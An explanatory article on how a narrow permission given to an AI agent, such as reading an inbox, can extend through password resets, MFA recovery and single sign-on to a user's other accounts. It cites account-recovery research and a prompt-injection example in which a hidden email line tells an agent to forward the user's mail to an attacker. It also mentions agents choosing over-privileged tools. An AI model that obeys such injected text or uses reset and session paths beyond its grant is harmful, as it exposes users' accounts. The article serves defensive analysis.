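# Transitive Authority: How Far a Narrow Permission Given to an AI Agent Can Reach

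## Permissions, authority and the accounts an agent uses

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as reading mail, filling in forms, running code and placing orders. Most of these tasks require access to somebody's accounts. The person who grants access usually has one account in mind. But many online services treat control of one account as proof of the right to use another, so access to the first can lead to a second, and then a third. Transitive authority is the authority an agent gains this way.

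Suppose Ruth lets an AI assistant read her inbox so that it can sort her mail and draft replies. She used the same email address to open accounts with an online shop, a code host (a site such as GitHub, where programmers keep their projects), a cloud server provider and her bank. She hasn't told the assistant about these accounts, and the screen where she approved the connection mentioned only mail. But all four services send messages to that address, and the assistant can read them. Some of those messages may be enough to get into an account. Whether the assistant has access to her cloud servers depends on which of two meanings of "access" is intended.

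*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions are what it may do to objects it can reach directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file without having permission, and neither of them breaks a rule of the system. Bob's authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to talk to him, and on her behavior. If she stops forwarding the text, he loses that authority even though no permission has changed.

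Ruth's assistant is in Bob's position. It has permission to read mail but none at the shop. If the shop emails a login code to the registered address and accepts it from anyone who enters it, the assistant may have authority there.

The words "permission" and "authority" still cause trouble, even among specialists. In *Permity*, an August 2026 thread on the cap-talk mailing list, Nicol (2026) complained that they are nearly synonyms in ordinary English and proposed a single coined word to cover both. Alan Karp, another list member, answered that permission is the ability to invoke something and authority is the effects of invoking it. He gave the example of a home page that only the administrator and the web server have permission to read. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and shows it, so the visitor has authority to see the contents without having permission to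 read the file. Someone who looked only at permissions might think it was safe to keep secrets in that file.

Karp concluded that authority can change while permission stays the same, because authority depends on how the invoked program behaves. If Ruth's bank started accepting emailed codes, her assistant's authority would grow even though nobody had changed the assistant's settings.

In the same thread, Matt Rice objected that "has authority" sounds as if somebody had authorised the effect, and said he preferred to speak of ability. His objection is fair as a point about English, but the technical sense of the word doesn't imply approval. Mark Miller, replying to Nicol, used "excess authority" for cases where a participant has more authority than anyone intended.

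### Effective authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), which proposes lending agents extra privileges for short periods, gives the most usable definition for AI agents. It treats a permission as a pair of an operation and a resource, such as reading a particular mailbox or deleting a particular server. An agent's effective authority at a given time is the set of all such pairs that it can cause the surrounding systems to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. For Ruth's assistant, the set certainly includes reading her messages and drafting replies, and it may include placing an order at the shop or changing a project at the code host. The set can change over time because credentials expire and services change their rules.

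Nobody in the example has a list of everything the agent can cause. Security depends on that full set, but as Parkinson and colleagues point out, whoever issues credentials can measure only the authority they issued. The gap between the two grows when tools contain their own credentials. It also grows when there are confused deputies, which are programs that use their own greater authority for a requester who lacks it. Ruth's mail provider has a record of the permission to read mail, but not of what the shop will do for someone who can read that mail.

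*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "effective authority" more narrowly, to mean what a governance system allows an agent to do at a given moment, within a ceiling that the agent's principal has declared. It uses "capability" for whatever the agent could technically do. An agent that has a working tool for placing stock orders, but is under a rule against placing them, has no effective authority to trade in this narrower sense. It does have that authority in Parkinson's sense, unless something outside the agent enforces the rule. Parkinson's wider sense suits the question of how far a narrow permission reaches.

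Two Unix commands in Miller and Shapiro's paper show part of the reason programs end up with more authority than they need. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" copies one file to another. The program receives two names, and to open whatever files those names might refer to, it has to run with all of its user's power to read and write files. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files first and passes them to the program already open. In principle, the program could then do its job with access to those two files and nothing else. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) makes the general point that no one can tell how much authority is adequate until a request arrives, so people give programs enough for anything they might have to do. An assistant that accepts open-ended requests in plain English is an extreme case.

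### Accounts, factors, sessions and tokens

An account is a service's record of a user and of what that user may do there. A person logs in with one or more factors, such as a password, a code sent by email or text message, or a passkey (a cryptographic key that works only at the site it was made for). NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, uses "factor" only for three broad classes (something you know, something you have, something you are) and calls the individual proofs "authenticators", but most people use "factor" for the proofs themselves. Account recovery is how a service restores access to someone who cannot log in, usually through a message to the registered address.

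Logging in starts a session. During the session, the user's browser or app sends a secret, often a cookie, with each request. The service treats any request with that secret as coming from the user and doesn't ask for the password again until the session ends.

Many services, called relying parties, let a user in once an identity provider, such as Google or Okta, has confirmed who the user is. Single sign-on is the use of one identity provider account to log in to many relying parties. Ruth may well have such an account without thinking of it as one, if the code host has a "sign in with" button for her email provider.

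Programs that act for a user have their own credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most large services follow, begins with the problems of the older practice of giving a program the user's password. The program had to store the password and got far more access than it needed, and the user could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other program too. Under OAuth, the user logs in at the service and approves a request, and the program receives an access token, a string that stands for a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of operations the token permits. In Hardt's example, a printing service gets access to a customer's photos without learning her password. The program often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old one expires, without the user being present.

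### How an agent gets into an account

Ruth most likely connected her assistant by token. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes the usual arrangement, in which the user signs in to Google and a consent screen lists what the assistant Claude will be able to do. Claude can then search, read, draft, send, reply to and forward mail. By default, it asks for approval before sending each message. In Auto mode, an automated check looks for risky actions instead, though Anthropic says it can miss some. Anthropic's directory entry, *Gmail*, lists the operations by name, including searching threads, getting a message, creating a draft and forwarding. These are permissions in the strict sense, and all of them concern mail.

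Other companies start with narrower permissions. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar* describes a base connection that can only read, with writing and sending added later. This prevents many of the things that could go wrong, but it does less to protect Ruth's other accounts, because an agent that can read her email can also read the login codes sent there.

A token can also grant much more access than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that uses a common kind of GitHub token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

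An agent can also get into an account with a stored password. 1Password, a password manager, can fill in a login for Claude after the user approves the particular item. Claude does not look at the page while this happens, so the password never enters the model's context. This protects the password well, but once logged in, the agent can do what the site allows a logged-in customer to do.

An agent may work in a browser where the user is already logged in. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, Claude clicks, types and fills out forms "using your existing logins". Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that its agent can access the same sites as the user, including those the user has signed in to. Both companies add safeguards. Google restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task and asks for confirmation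 before it sends communications or opens sites with highly sensitive financial data. But there is no list of scopes to read, and the agent starts from whatever Ruth is logged in to that day, which could include all four of her accounts. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can avoid this by running in a "logged out mode", which starts without existing cookies or logins.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Work runs a separate browser on a remote machine. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* explains that since 25 August 2026, users can type a password into a form that the model does not see. They then stay signed in for later tasks until the session expires or they clear the browser's data. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a test in which the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and the agent could then use them from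 a Mac as well.

Coding agents often don't need to be connected to accounts. Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator* that a coding agent inherits whatever credentials are already on the developer's machine, such as a GitHub token, a cloud login, or a key for publishing software packages. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers, the programs through which agents call outside services. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. *AI Identity* (2026) offers the explanation that OAuth assumes a user who is present to consent and a single step from one program to one service, while agents act long after the user has left. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged end up reusing the user's own token or issuing broad fixed keys.

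### How excess authority turns into harm

Unused authority does no harm. Harm comes when the agent makes a mistake or oversteps, when hostile text steers it, or when someone steals its credentials.

An agent can make harmful mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Google warns that its browser agent may click the wrong link, put the wrong quantity in a shopping cart or complete a purchase without permission. Agents also choose more powerful tools than a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have worked. The standard remedy is to ask the user first. Parkinson and colleagues also cite one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which could mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that users had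 stopped reading them.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an agent reading it acts against its user's wishes. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to draft email replies, and a hidden line in one message tells it to forward the user's other mail to the attacker. Inboxes are vulnerable because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. In *Agentic Email* (2026), the programmer Martin Fowler notes that an agent with full use of a mailbox combines untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to send data out, which Simon Willison has named the "lethal trifecta". Fowler finds this more worrying because so many password resets go through email. As of February 2026, he had heard of no major breach from such a set-up.

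Models have since become much harder to fool. In Anthropic's current test, which uses attacks from professional red-teamers, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5, before any further safeguards. With full safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5. The harm a successful attack can do depends on the agent's authority, so a 0.3% success rate is a greater risk for an agent in a browser logged in to a bank than for one that can only read a calendar.

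A thief who has the token for Ruth's assistant can read her mail however well the assistant behaves, because theft bypasses the model's judgement. Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, and developers leave them exposed. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in agent-tool configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid. A stolen session cookie can be worse than a stolen password because, as Notebookcheck points out, it opens the account without the second factor.

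### Reach and behaviour

Effective authority describes what an agent could cause, not what it will do. Miller and Shapiro write that nobody can predict in general whether a given party will gain a permission, but a cautious analysis can reliably rule this out or conclude that it might happen. An analysis based only on how permissions are arranged treats every program as hostile, which is safe but overstates the danger. Knowing how some of the programs on the path behave makes the estimate more precise.

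Suppose Ruth's bank never accepts email as proof of anything and her assistant has no other way in. Then the assistant cannot get into her bank account, whatever model it runs on. It might still be able to get into her shop account, even if it has sorted her mail for years without accessing it.

The shop's rules and the assistant's good conduct can both prevent access to the inbox from leading to an unwanted order, but the shop's rules deserve more trust. Its login procedure is fixed code that someone can inspect, while the assistant's conduct comes from a model that reads strangers' text all day. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that grants should describe effects, because interfaces change and the effects are what people meant to allow. It adds that "alignment is not a substitute for authorization". On that view, an estimate of Ruth's exposure can take the shop's rules into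 account but should assume nothing about the assistant's conduct.

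## How access to an inbox extends through account recovery

If Ruth forgets her password for an online shop, she can usually reset it by email. She clicks a link on the login page and enters her email address. The shop finds the account registered to that address and emails her a one-time link or code, which she uses to choose a new password. This process confirms only that somebody could read a message sent to the registered address, but the shop assumes that person is Ruth.

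The shop has therefore handed the security of its accounts to Ruth's mail provider. Li, Chen and colleagues explained why so many sites accept this arrangement in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (2022). A site saves the cost of building its own checks or paying a phone company to deliver text messages. Users don't have to give a phone number to a site they barely trust, or remember another secret. Mail providers benefit too, since people need an email address to open accounts elsewhere.

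Read-only access to the mailbox is enough for a reset if the assistant also has some way to act on what it reads, such as a browser. The request goes to the shop's website, and nobody has to reply to the shop's message. If the assistant can search Ruth's mail but cannot open a web page or pass text to anyone else, it can see the code but cannot use it.

A strong login on the mailbox, such as a passkey, doesn't help here, because Ruth has already given the assistant access and its token works without her logging in again.

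### How many sites accept email alone

*Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) measured how common this is. The researchers started from the 500 most visited websites in the Alexa ranking and opened accounts by hand wherever they could, which gave them 239 sites with some way to recover an account. Most of the others shared a login system with a site already on the list, had no login, or used a language the researchers could not work in. Some required a local phone number or a membership.

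Email was part of account recovery at 232 of the 239 sites (97.1%). The paper's introduction gives 92.5%, but the count in its table supports the higher figure. At 213 sites (89.1%), email alone was enough to reset the password.

A new password is not always enough to get into an account. Twelve of the 213 sites also required a username that could not be found in the mailbox. To test for automatic checks on suspicious logins, Li and colleagues logged in to each site from the same computer every day for a week, waited three weeks, and tried again from what looked like a different computer in another country. These checks ruled out seven more sites. That left 194, or 81.1%, where access to the mailbox was enough to enter the account.

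Thirty-five of the sites offered two-factor login. The researchers did not treat these as protected, because the feature was off by default and few people turned it on. They cite an estimate that at most 6.4% of Google's users had enabled it in 2015. The 81.1% figure therefore overstates the risk for people who do enable it.

An agent that can enter an account may also be unable to spend money in it. Some shops in the study asked for card details again before taking an order or shipping to a new address. Ruth's assistant might get into her shop account and not be able to order anything, but it could still read her home address and order history.

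Financial sites were the exception. None of the six in the sample would reset a password by email alone, and they usually asked for two or three proofs together. Six is a small number, and the study excluded most online banks because only existing customers could register. Still, the result gives some reason to think that Ruth's bank account is harder to reach through her inbox than her shop account.

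Li and colleagues checked the same 239 sites again in April 2019, about two years after the first round. Forty-one had changed. Five of these had gone offline or stopped offering logins, 19 had added recovery methods and six had removed some. More sites accepted email alone than before.

### Getting past a second factor

Ruth's obvious defence is to turn on a second factor, such as a code from an app on her phone. But people lose phones, so sites that offer a second factor also need a way to let users back in without it. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, tested what happens then. (MFA is multi-factor authentication, which includes two-factor login.)

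In August and September 2022, the researchers opened accounts at 71 sites: 28 highly ranked, 27 drawn at random, and 16 picked by hand, mostly for unusual recovery policies. They turned on MFA, waited a week and tried to log in without the second factor. If a site had no automatic way to bypass it, they wrote to the support desk that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They still had the password and access to the registered inbox.

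Recovery succeeded for 37 of the 71 accounts (52.1%) and failed for 30, and there was never an answer about the other four. Access to the inbox was enough in 26 of the 37 successful cases, or 36.6% of all 71 accounts. The 52.1% covers every method that worked, though it is sometimes reported as the share recovered through email alone, for instance in Wang, Arora and Reiter's *The 2FA Illusion* (2025).

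Four sites let the researchers back in after the first request without asking anything further. Two asked the account's owner to approve the reset, but sent the question to the same inbox the request had come from. Nine let the researchers in after explicitly warning that they would not. Other sites asked for details about the account, such as the date it was opened, but Amft and colleagues note that some of the answers were in the inbox.

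Permission to send mail matters more here than in an ordinary password reset, because in many of these recoveries the researchers wrote to a support desk from the registered address. An assistant that could only read Ruth's mail could not have sent those messages.

The accounts in the study were new, free and nearly empty. Some support staff let the researchers back in because there was nothing to steal, while others told them to open a new account. The researchers skipped sites that required a contract or an identity document at sign-up, which excluded ordinary banks.

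Ruth would have difficulty finding out in advance how her own services handle recovery. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 sites that offer MFA and found that 321 published nothing about recovering from a lost factor. At the 71 sites they tested, the actual procedure never fully matched the documented one.

### When two factors amount to one

Between August and October 2024, Wang and colleagues studied automatic password resets, which involve no support staff, at 50 major shopping, social media, entertainment, travel, email and finance sites. At each site, they logged in, reset the password, turned on two-factor login if it was offered, and reset the password again. They wrote each site's rules as Boolean expressions so that they could combine its login rule with its reset rule.

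Their worked example is a site that asks for a password and a code sent by text message. Write X for access to the account, P for the password, and S for the ability to read the text messages. The login rule is:

X ⇐ P ∧ S

This means that P and S together are sufficient for X. Now suppose that the site will also reset a forgotten password for anyone who can read a code sent by text message:

P ⇐ S

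Anyone who has S can therefore get P. Putting S in place of P in the login rule gives S ∧ S, which is the same as S:

X ⇐ S

The login page requires two factors, but anyone with the second can use it to replace the first, so access to text messages is enough to open the account. Real sites have longer rules with several alternatives. Wang and colleagues simplified these rules with Karnaugh maps, a grid method from circuit design for reducing a Boolean expression to a shorter equivalent.

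The result depends on which factor resets the password. Suppose the site resets passwords by email (P ⇐ E) and still requires a text code at login. The combined rule is then X ⇐ E ∧ S. The password no longer matters, because email can replace it, but someone with only the inbox cannot get in. With two-factor login on, Ruth's assistant could get in through email alone only at a site that resets passwords by email and accepts an emailed code as the second step.

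The table shows how many sites in Wang and colleagues' sample each kind of proof could open on its own, first under only the login rule and then with password resets included.

| Proof | One-factor login (49 sites) | With resets | Two-factor login (33 sites) | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 8 | 44 | 0 | 6 |
| Text messages or calls | 8 | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| Authenticator app | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
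| Passkey | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Email was sufficient at 44 of the 49 sites that allow one-factor login, and at 36 of those only because of the reset rule. With two-factor login on, it was sufficient at 6 of 33. Eighteen of the 33 would still reset a password by email alone, so in most of those cases the second factor kept the inbox from being enough. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the 33 include only sites that offer two-factor login. Only one of the 33 required it, so Ruth usually gets the protection only if she has turned it on. Otherwise, the one-factor results apply to her.

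At 12 of the 33 sites (36.4%), two-factor login reduced to a single factor in the way the example describes. The count leaves out passkeys, which ten sites accept as a complete two-factor login because the user also has to unlock the device that holds the key. The second factor at the 12 sites still keeps out a thief who has only Ruth's password, and stolen passwords are a common problem, so Wang and colleagues seem to overstate when they call the extra protection largely an "illusion". But the second factor adds nothing against somebody who already controls the channel that resets the password, and an agent with access to an inbox may be in that position.

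None of the 50 sites relied on passkeys alone. If Ruth adds a passkey at her code host, she gets a safer way to log in, but anyone may still be able to request an emailed reset.

A sample of 50 prominent sites is weak evidence about the rest of the web. Wang and colleagues also assumed that an intruder already knows personal details such as a date of birth or social security number, so they counted a site as open to email alone even if it required these details as well as an emailed code. They also left out automatic checks on suspicious logins. Both choices probably overstate what access to an inbox allows, especially at financial sites, which are the most likely to ask for personal details. Five of the 50 sites were financial, but the paper does not name the sites with weaknesses, so it doesn't show whether banks are still an exception.

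### Inboxes that recover other inboxes

The same substitution works between accounts, and an account access graph maps it across everything a person owns. Email accounts are a simple case because each needs its own recovery method, often another email address.

In *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021), Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert asked 23 students in the Czech Republic to list every email account they could remember and look up where each one sent its recovery messages. The students listed 138 accounts, and the researchers drew 27 maps of the connections between the accounts.

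Seven students had a loop, typically two accounts that each served as the recovery address for the other, so anyone who got into one had a way into both. In other maps, the chain led from an important account to one the student had stopped looking after. Eight maps ended in an account the student could no longer open, four in one the student considered unimportant, and three in someone else's account. Five maps showed no apparent weakness, and in all five the student had put two-factor login on the important accounts.

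These chains can defeat a sensible precaution. Suppose Ruth is wary of giving the assistant her main inbox, so she connects an old address she uses for newsletters. Years ago, she made that address the recovery address for her main account. A reset message for the main account may now go to the inbox the assistant reads, and access to the main account can in turn give access to her accounts at the shop and the code host. Whether this works depends on what else her main provider asks for, but Ruth probably hasn't thought about it. Twenty-one of the 23 students had set up recovery because their provider prompted them to, and ten were unhappy with something they noticed in their own map.

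The students were all between 19 and 26, and half of them studied computer science. Kraus and colleagues had no data on how often anyone exploits such chains.

### Two-factor recovery and its cost

*Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, audited account recovery at 22 popular sites, all of which offered MFA, and found at least one security issue at every site. The slides list 17 weaknesses (seven design flaws, six weak policies and four missing good practices), although the closing recap counts 15. The slides do not show how many sites had each weakness. The finding that every site had an issue is less alarming than it sounds, because the list includes a missing activity log as well as a reset that skips the second factor.

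Their main recommendation is that recovery should always require two factors, because a site cannot verify that the recovery inbox is still under its owner's control. In Boolean terms, the reset rule would change from P ⇐ E to something like P ⇐ E ∧ A, where A is a code from an authenticator app. Ruth's assistant could then read the reset message but could not complete the reset without the code. Of the 33 two-factor sites that Wang and colleagues tested, 12 already required two factors for a reset, and none of these is among the 12 that reduce to one factor.

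Rao and Sonkeri also want sites to collect at least two verified methods of different types at signup, so that users have a backup. Reset codes should expire quickly. A successful recovery should force a new password and end every other session on the account.

Stricter recovery locks out more honest users, and the 30 accounts that Amft and colleagues lost show how this can happen. Thirteen sites required identity documents or similar proof, which the researchers declined to send. Ten refused anyone who had neither the original factor nor the backup method. At six, the researchers had no usable way to contact support. Someone who really had lost a phone and wallet together might also have been locked out.

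The researchers deliberately left their backup codes unused, so a careful user would have kept access to some of those accounts. But sites do little to encourage such care, and only six of the 39 where the researchers set up backup codes tried to check that they had saved them. Amft and colleagues recommend that sites ask during set-up for everything they will later require, warn users clearly that they could lose the account, and test from time to time that the recovery method still works.

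Email recovery has lasted partly because it gets people back into their accounts. In Google research cited by Kraus and colleagues, it restored 75% of accounts, compared with 14% for secret questions. Two-factor recovery is probably worth the lockouts for Ruth's cloud servers, but probably not for an account that holds only a newsletter subscription.

### Asking for more when a request looks wrong

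Risk-based recovery is meant to avoid some of these lockouts. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes how, when someone asks for a reset, the service compares the network address, browser and other details of the request with the account's history. If they match, the ordinary reset goes ahead. If they differ somewhat, the service asks for additional proof. If they look very suspicious, it may refuse the reset, which can turn away a real user who is travelling with a new laptop.

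The researchers tested five large services between 2021 and 2023 and found risk-based recovery at Google, Amazon and LinkedIn. Google's version was the most elaborate. In one test, the researchers pretended to have lost access to the registered inbox of an account that used a phone as its second factor. From a familiar browser, they could confirm the phone, register a new email address and receive a reset message there after 48 hours, while Google notified the account's owner that a recovery was under way. Google did not offer this option from an unfamiliar browser. Amazon and LinkedIn responded to suspicious requests only with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. LinkedIn also asked for the second factor during every recovery if the user had set one up.

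Büttner and colleagues rank the extra checks from easiest to hardest for an attacker: no check, a CAPTCHA, a question about background knowledge such as an old password, and a second factor the user set up beforehand.

Only the last of these is likely to stop an agent that has Ruth's inbox. Researchers had built programs that solve CAPTCHAs before the study. The inbox may hold the answers to background questions. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that found credit card numbers in 16% of the primary email accounts it examined and social security numbers in 20%. The risk score may not help much either. If the assistant works inside Ruth's own browser, its requests come from her usual device and network, so the service may detect nothing unusual.

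### Protecting the reset message itself

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy at the mail provider, called Secure Email Account Recovery (SEAR). The shop marks each reset message with a line in its header. The mail provider checks the message's cryptographic signature to confirm that the shop sent it, then keeps the content on its own server and delivers a link in its place. To see the original message, Ruth follows the link and gives the mail provider a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to her phone. Her other mail arrives as before.

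The researchers designed this to protect against thieves with stolen mail passwords, but it also suits agents. Any program that fetches Ruth's mail would receive the link but not the content behind it, so she could let the assistant read her whole inbox without giving it the means to reset her other passwords. Login codes sent by email would need the same protection. The basic design does not cover them, but Li and colleagues suggest extending it to other sensitive messages.

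The scheme needs little extra computing. In a test by Li and colleagues, a reset message took 8.1% more processor time than an ordinary one, and reset messages made up between 0.3% and 0.5% of the mail in seven accounts they checked. Getting companies to adopt the scheme is harder. The mail provider and the site both have to take part; otherwise, the reset message arrives in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues expect companies to adopt it as they compete for security-minded users. This is a guess, since they tested only a prototype on two servers and left out the second login step.

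### Alerts through another channel

Many sites send an alert when somebody resets a password. Wang and colleagues point out that the alert does little good if it goes to the same inbox as the reset link, because an intruder there can delete it. A read-only assistant cannot delete the alert, but one that sorts mail might file it under routine notices before Ruth sees it, without hostile intent.

Wang and colleagues recommend sending alerts through a channel that the site does not use to authenticate the user. Rao and Sonkeri recommend notifying the recovery address and any open session as soon as someone requests a recovery, and every available channel if the recovery succeeds. Ruth would then see a notice in the shop's app even if she missed the email.

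An alert that arrives after a reset can only limit the damage, so alerts work best when the site also delays the reset. Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested waited between 3 and 14 days before turning off MFA, and sent several warnings in the meantime so that the real owner could object. They sent those warnings to the registered inbox, where an assistant like Ruth's might read them first.

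## How one login opens other services through single sign-on

Unlike a password reset, single sign-on can open an account without leaving a message in Ruth's inbox. Suppose her email provider is Google and her code host has a "Sign in with Google" button. If her browser already has a Google session, an agent working in that browser may be able to log in to her code host account by clicking the button, without a password or verification code.

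An agent that has only a token for Ruth's mail cannot use single sign-on to open her other services, because permission to read Gmail is not a login session at Google. The risk comes from agents that work in a browser where she is logged in to Google.

### An OpenID Connect login, step by step

Most of these buttons use OAuth or OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells a site who the user is. Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018), in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, set out the most common form of the login, known as the authorization code flow. For Ruth and her code host, it works like this:

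1. Ruth clicks the button. The code host redirects her browser to Google with a request that names the code host, the information it wants (such as a user ID and email address) and the web address for the reply.
2. Google checks whether the browser already has a Google session. If not, Ruth logs in and Google sets a cookie for the new session. If there is a session, Google may skip the login, unless the code host has requested a fresh one.
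3. Google asks Ruth to agree to share the information. It normally asks only once for each site.
4. Google redirects her browser back to the code host with a temporary code in the web address.
5. The code host's server sends the code to Google's server and receives an identity token and an access token. The identity token, which Google signs, contains an identifier that belongs only to Ruth. The access token lets the code host call Google for more information about her.
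6. The code host finds the account that matches the identity token, logs Ruth in and sets its own cookie. It doesn't need to contact Google again until that cookie expires.

*interID* (2026) describes a safeguard called PKCE, in which the site must also prove in step 5 that it made the original request, so a stolen code is useless to anyone else. But PKCE protects only the exchange between the two companies and doesn't check who or what is using Ruth's browser.

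Authority can spread at two points in this process. Google may accept an existing session in place of a new login, so control of the browser can be enough to enter the code host. The code host's session is also separate from Google's, so it can continue after Ruth logs out of Google or changes her Google password.

### When an existing session is enough

Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested 29 websites and 66 iPhone apps that accepted Facebook logins. They opened an account at each one through Facebook, used it as a customer would, and logged out. Then they put the Facebook session cookie into a clean browser and tried to get back into the accounts without the Facebook password. They were simulating a thief with a stolen cookie, but the test also shows what a program could do with a session its user left open.

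Only two of the 95 services consistently required a fresh Facebook login. At most of the others, the researchers could do whatever the account's owner could, such as reading private messages or ordering goods. A few services restricted some access. For example, one travel service showed bookings but required the Facebook password before showing payment details.

OpenID Connect lets any site request a fresh login, so the weakness is in how sites use the standard. Ghasemisharif and colleagues point out that site owners have good reason to make logging in as easy as possible.

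Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, members of the same group, later automated the test in *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws* (2022). They started from the 100,000 highest-ranked sites on another list and logged in to 1,900 of them through Facebook. Only 0.8% of the sites they tested fully enforced a fresh login.

A site can sometimes identify a user through single sign-on without a click, but only if the user has signed in to that site through the same identity provider before. Westers, Mayer and Jannett (2026), in *Single Sign-On Privacy*, searched the front pages of a million sites for login requests that start when the page loads, and found about 11,000. They then visited 1,666 sites while signed in to the identity provider, and 922 of those sites received the user's identity without any action by the user.

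The result is mainly about privacy, since learning who a visitor is matters less than giving the visitor control of an account. But it also shows that much of the sign-on exchange can run unnoticed. Google told the researchers that the hidden requests are essential to its one-tap sign-in, and Facebook said they were not a privacy or security concern. FedCM, a newer feature that lets the browser manage the login, stopped 3,379 of 4,023 hidden requests to Google. At the time, only Chromium-based browsers fully supported it.

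### Which accounts a login can open

In the 2018 study, Ghasemisharif and colleagues found single sign-on at 57,555 (6.30%) of the 912,206 sites their program could read. The share was 10.8% among the top 100,000 sites. Facebook was the most common identity provider.

Jannett, Westers and colleagues, in *SoK* (2024), scanned a million sites in July 2023 and found single sign-on at 5% of them, with Google now the most common provider. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that single sign-on had declined, because the two studies used different lists of sites and different detection methods. Jannett and colleagues found that the program from the 2022 audit missed 38% of login buttons, and their own could not get past some anti-bot checks. Of the 1,000 most popular sites, 30% offered single sign-on, which is the more relevant figure for Ruth.

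In Wang and colleagues' sample of 50 major sites from 2024, 15 sites, also 30%, offered single sign-on, and 14 of those accepted Google. Four of the ten shopping sites offered single sign-on, but none of the ten travel sites or five financial sites did, so Ruth's bank again looks harder to reach than her shop.

Single sign-on is also spreading beyond the large technology companies. *One Click to Leak* (2026) found that the number of websites accepting logins confirmed by a mobile phone operator grew over a year, including in sectors that handle valuable data.

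*An Investigation of Identity-Account Inconsistency in Single Sign-On* (Liu, Gao and Wang, 2021) gives reason to think that Ruth's Google session may open accounts she didn't create with the Google button. An identity token usually contains a permanent user ID, which the identity provider never reassigns, and an email address. If Ruth opened her shop account with an email address and password, the shop has no Google ID for her. When somebody signs in through Google with her address, the shop has to decide whether a matching address is enough to open her account.

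Liu and colleagues tried this at 100 popular sites, using Google's business mail service and a domain they owned. At 79 of them, the matching address was enough, and the site then linked the account to the Google identity. This is convenient for Ruth and does no harm while she alone controls the address. But a Google session may therefore open accounts she never connected to Google.

Adding a login route can also weaken a second factor. In the notation used earlier for password resets, let G stand for the use of Ruth's Google session and ∨ for "or". If the shop normally asks for a password (P) and a code sent to her phone (S), but does no further checks after a Google login, which Liu and colleagues describe as typical, the rule is:

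X ⇐ (P ∧ S) ∨ G

The phone code protects only the password route. Anyone who can use the Google session gets in without it.

Matching accounts by email address can let in the wrong person when an address gets a new owner. Fifty-two of the 100 sites let a user in if the email address matched, even when the account had a different user ID on file. At 41 sites, the old and new owners of an address could both sign in to the same account. Gmail does not reissue abandoned addresses, but the three other public mail services in the study did. All four business mail services let an administrator give a deleted address to somebody else. If Ruth used a work address and her employer later gave it to a new colleague, the colleague's agent might be able to sign in to her old accounts.

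### Identity providers that accept each other

Many identity providers are also relying parties. Of the 65 that Ghasemisharif and colleagues examined in 2018, 52% let users log in through another one. Suppose Ruth's cloud server provider has no Google button but accepts logins from her code host. Write C for access to the cloud account and H for access to the code host:

C ⇐ H and H ⇐ G, so C ⇐ G

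A Google session can then reach the cloud servers in two steps, the simplest form of transitive authority, even though Google and the cloud provider have no arrangement with each other.

Ghasemisharif and colleagues estimated how many sites such chains add. Among the top 100,000 sites, 7,287 accepted Facebook logins directly. Another 226 did not, but accepted logins from an identity provider that did, an increase of 3.1%. That is a small share of the web, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose servers run on one of the additional sites. The estimate assumes that users have linked the necessary accounts, and the researchers had no data on how often people do.

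Some sites add another company to the chain without telling the user. *Identity Broker Analysis* found that 25% of websites with single sign-on use a broker, a service that handles logins from several identity providers for the site. The study found flaws in more than 50 brokers, which put over 2,000 websites at risk. The 2022 audit had already found 36 cases in which several websites shared a single registration at Facebook, so a break-in at whoever managed a registration could have affected every site that shared it. When Ruth clicks the Google button on a site, she may also be trusting a company she has never heard of.

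### Sessions that outlast the login

NIST prefers sessions to repeated logins because people who have to keep proving their identity look for ways around it. However, each relying party then has its own session, which somebody may later need to end.

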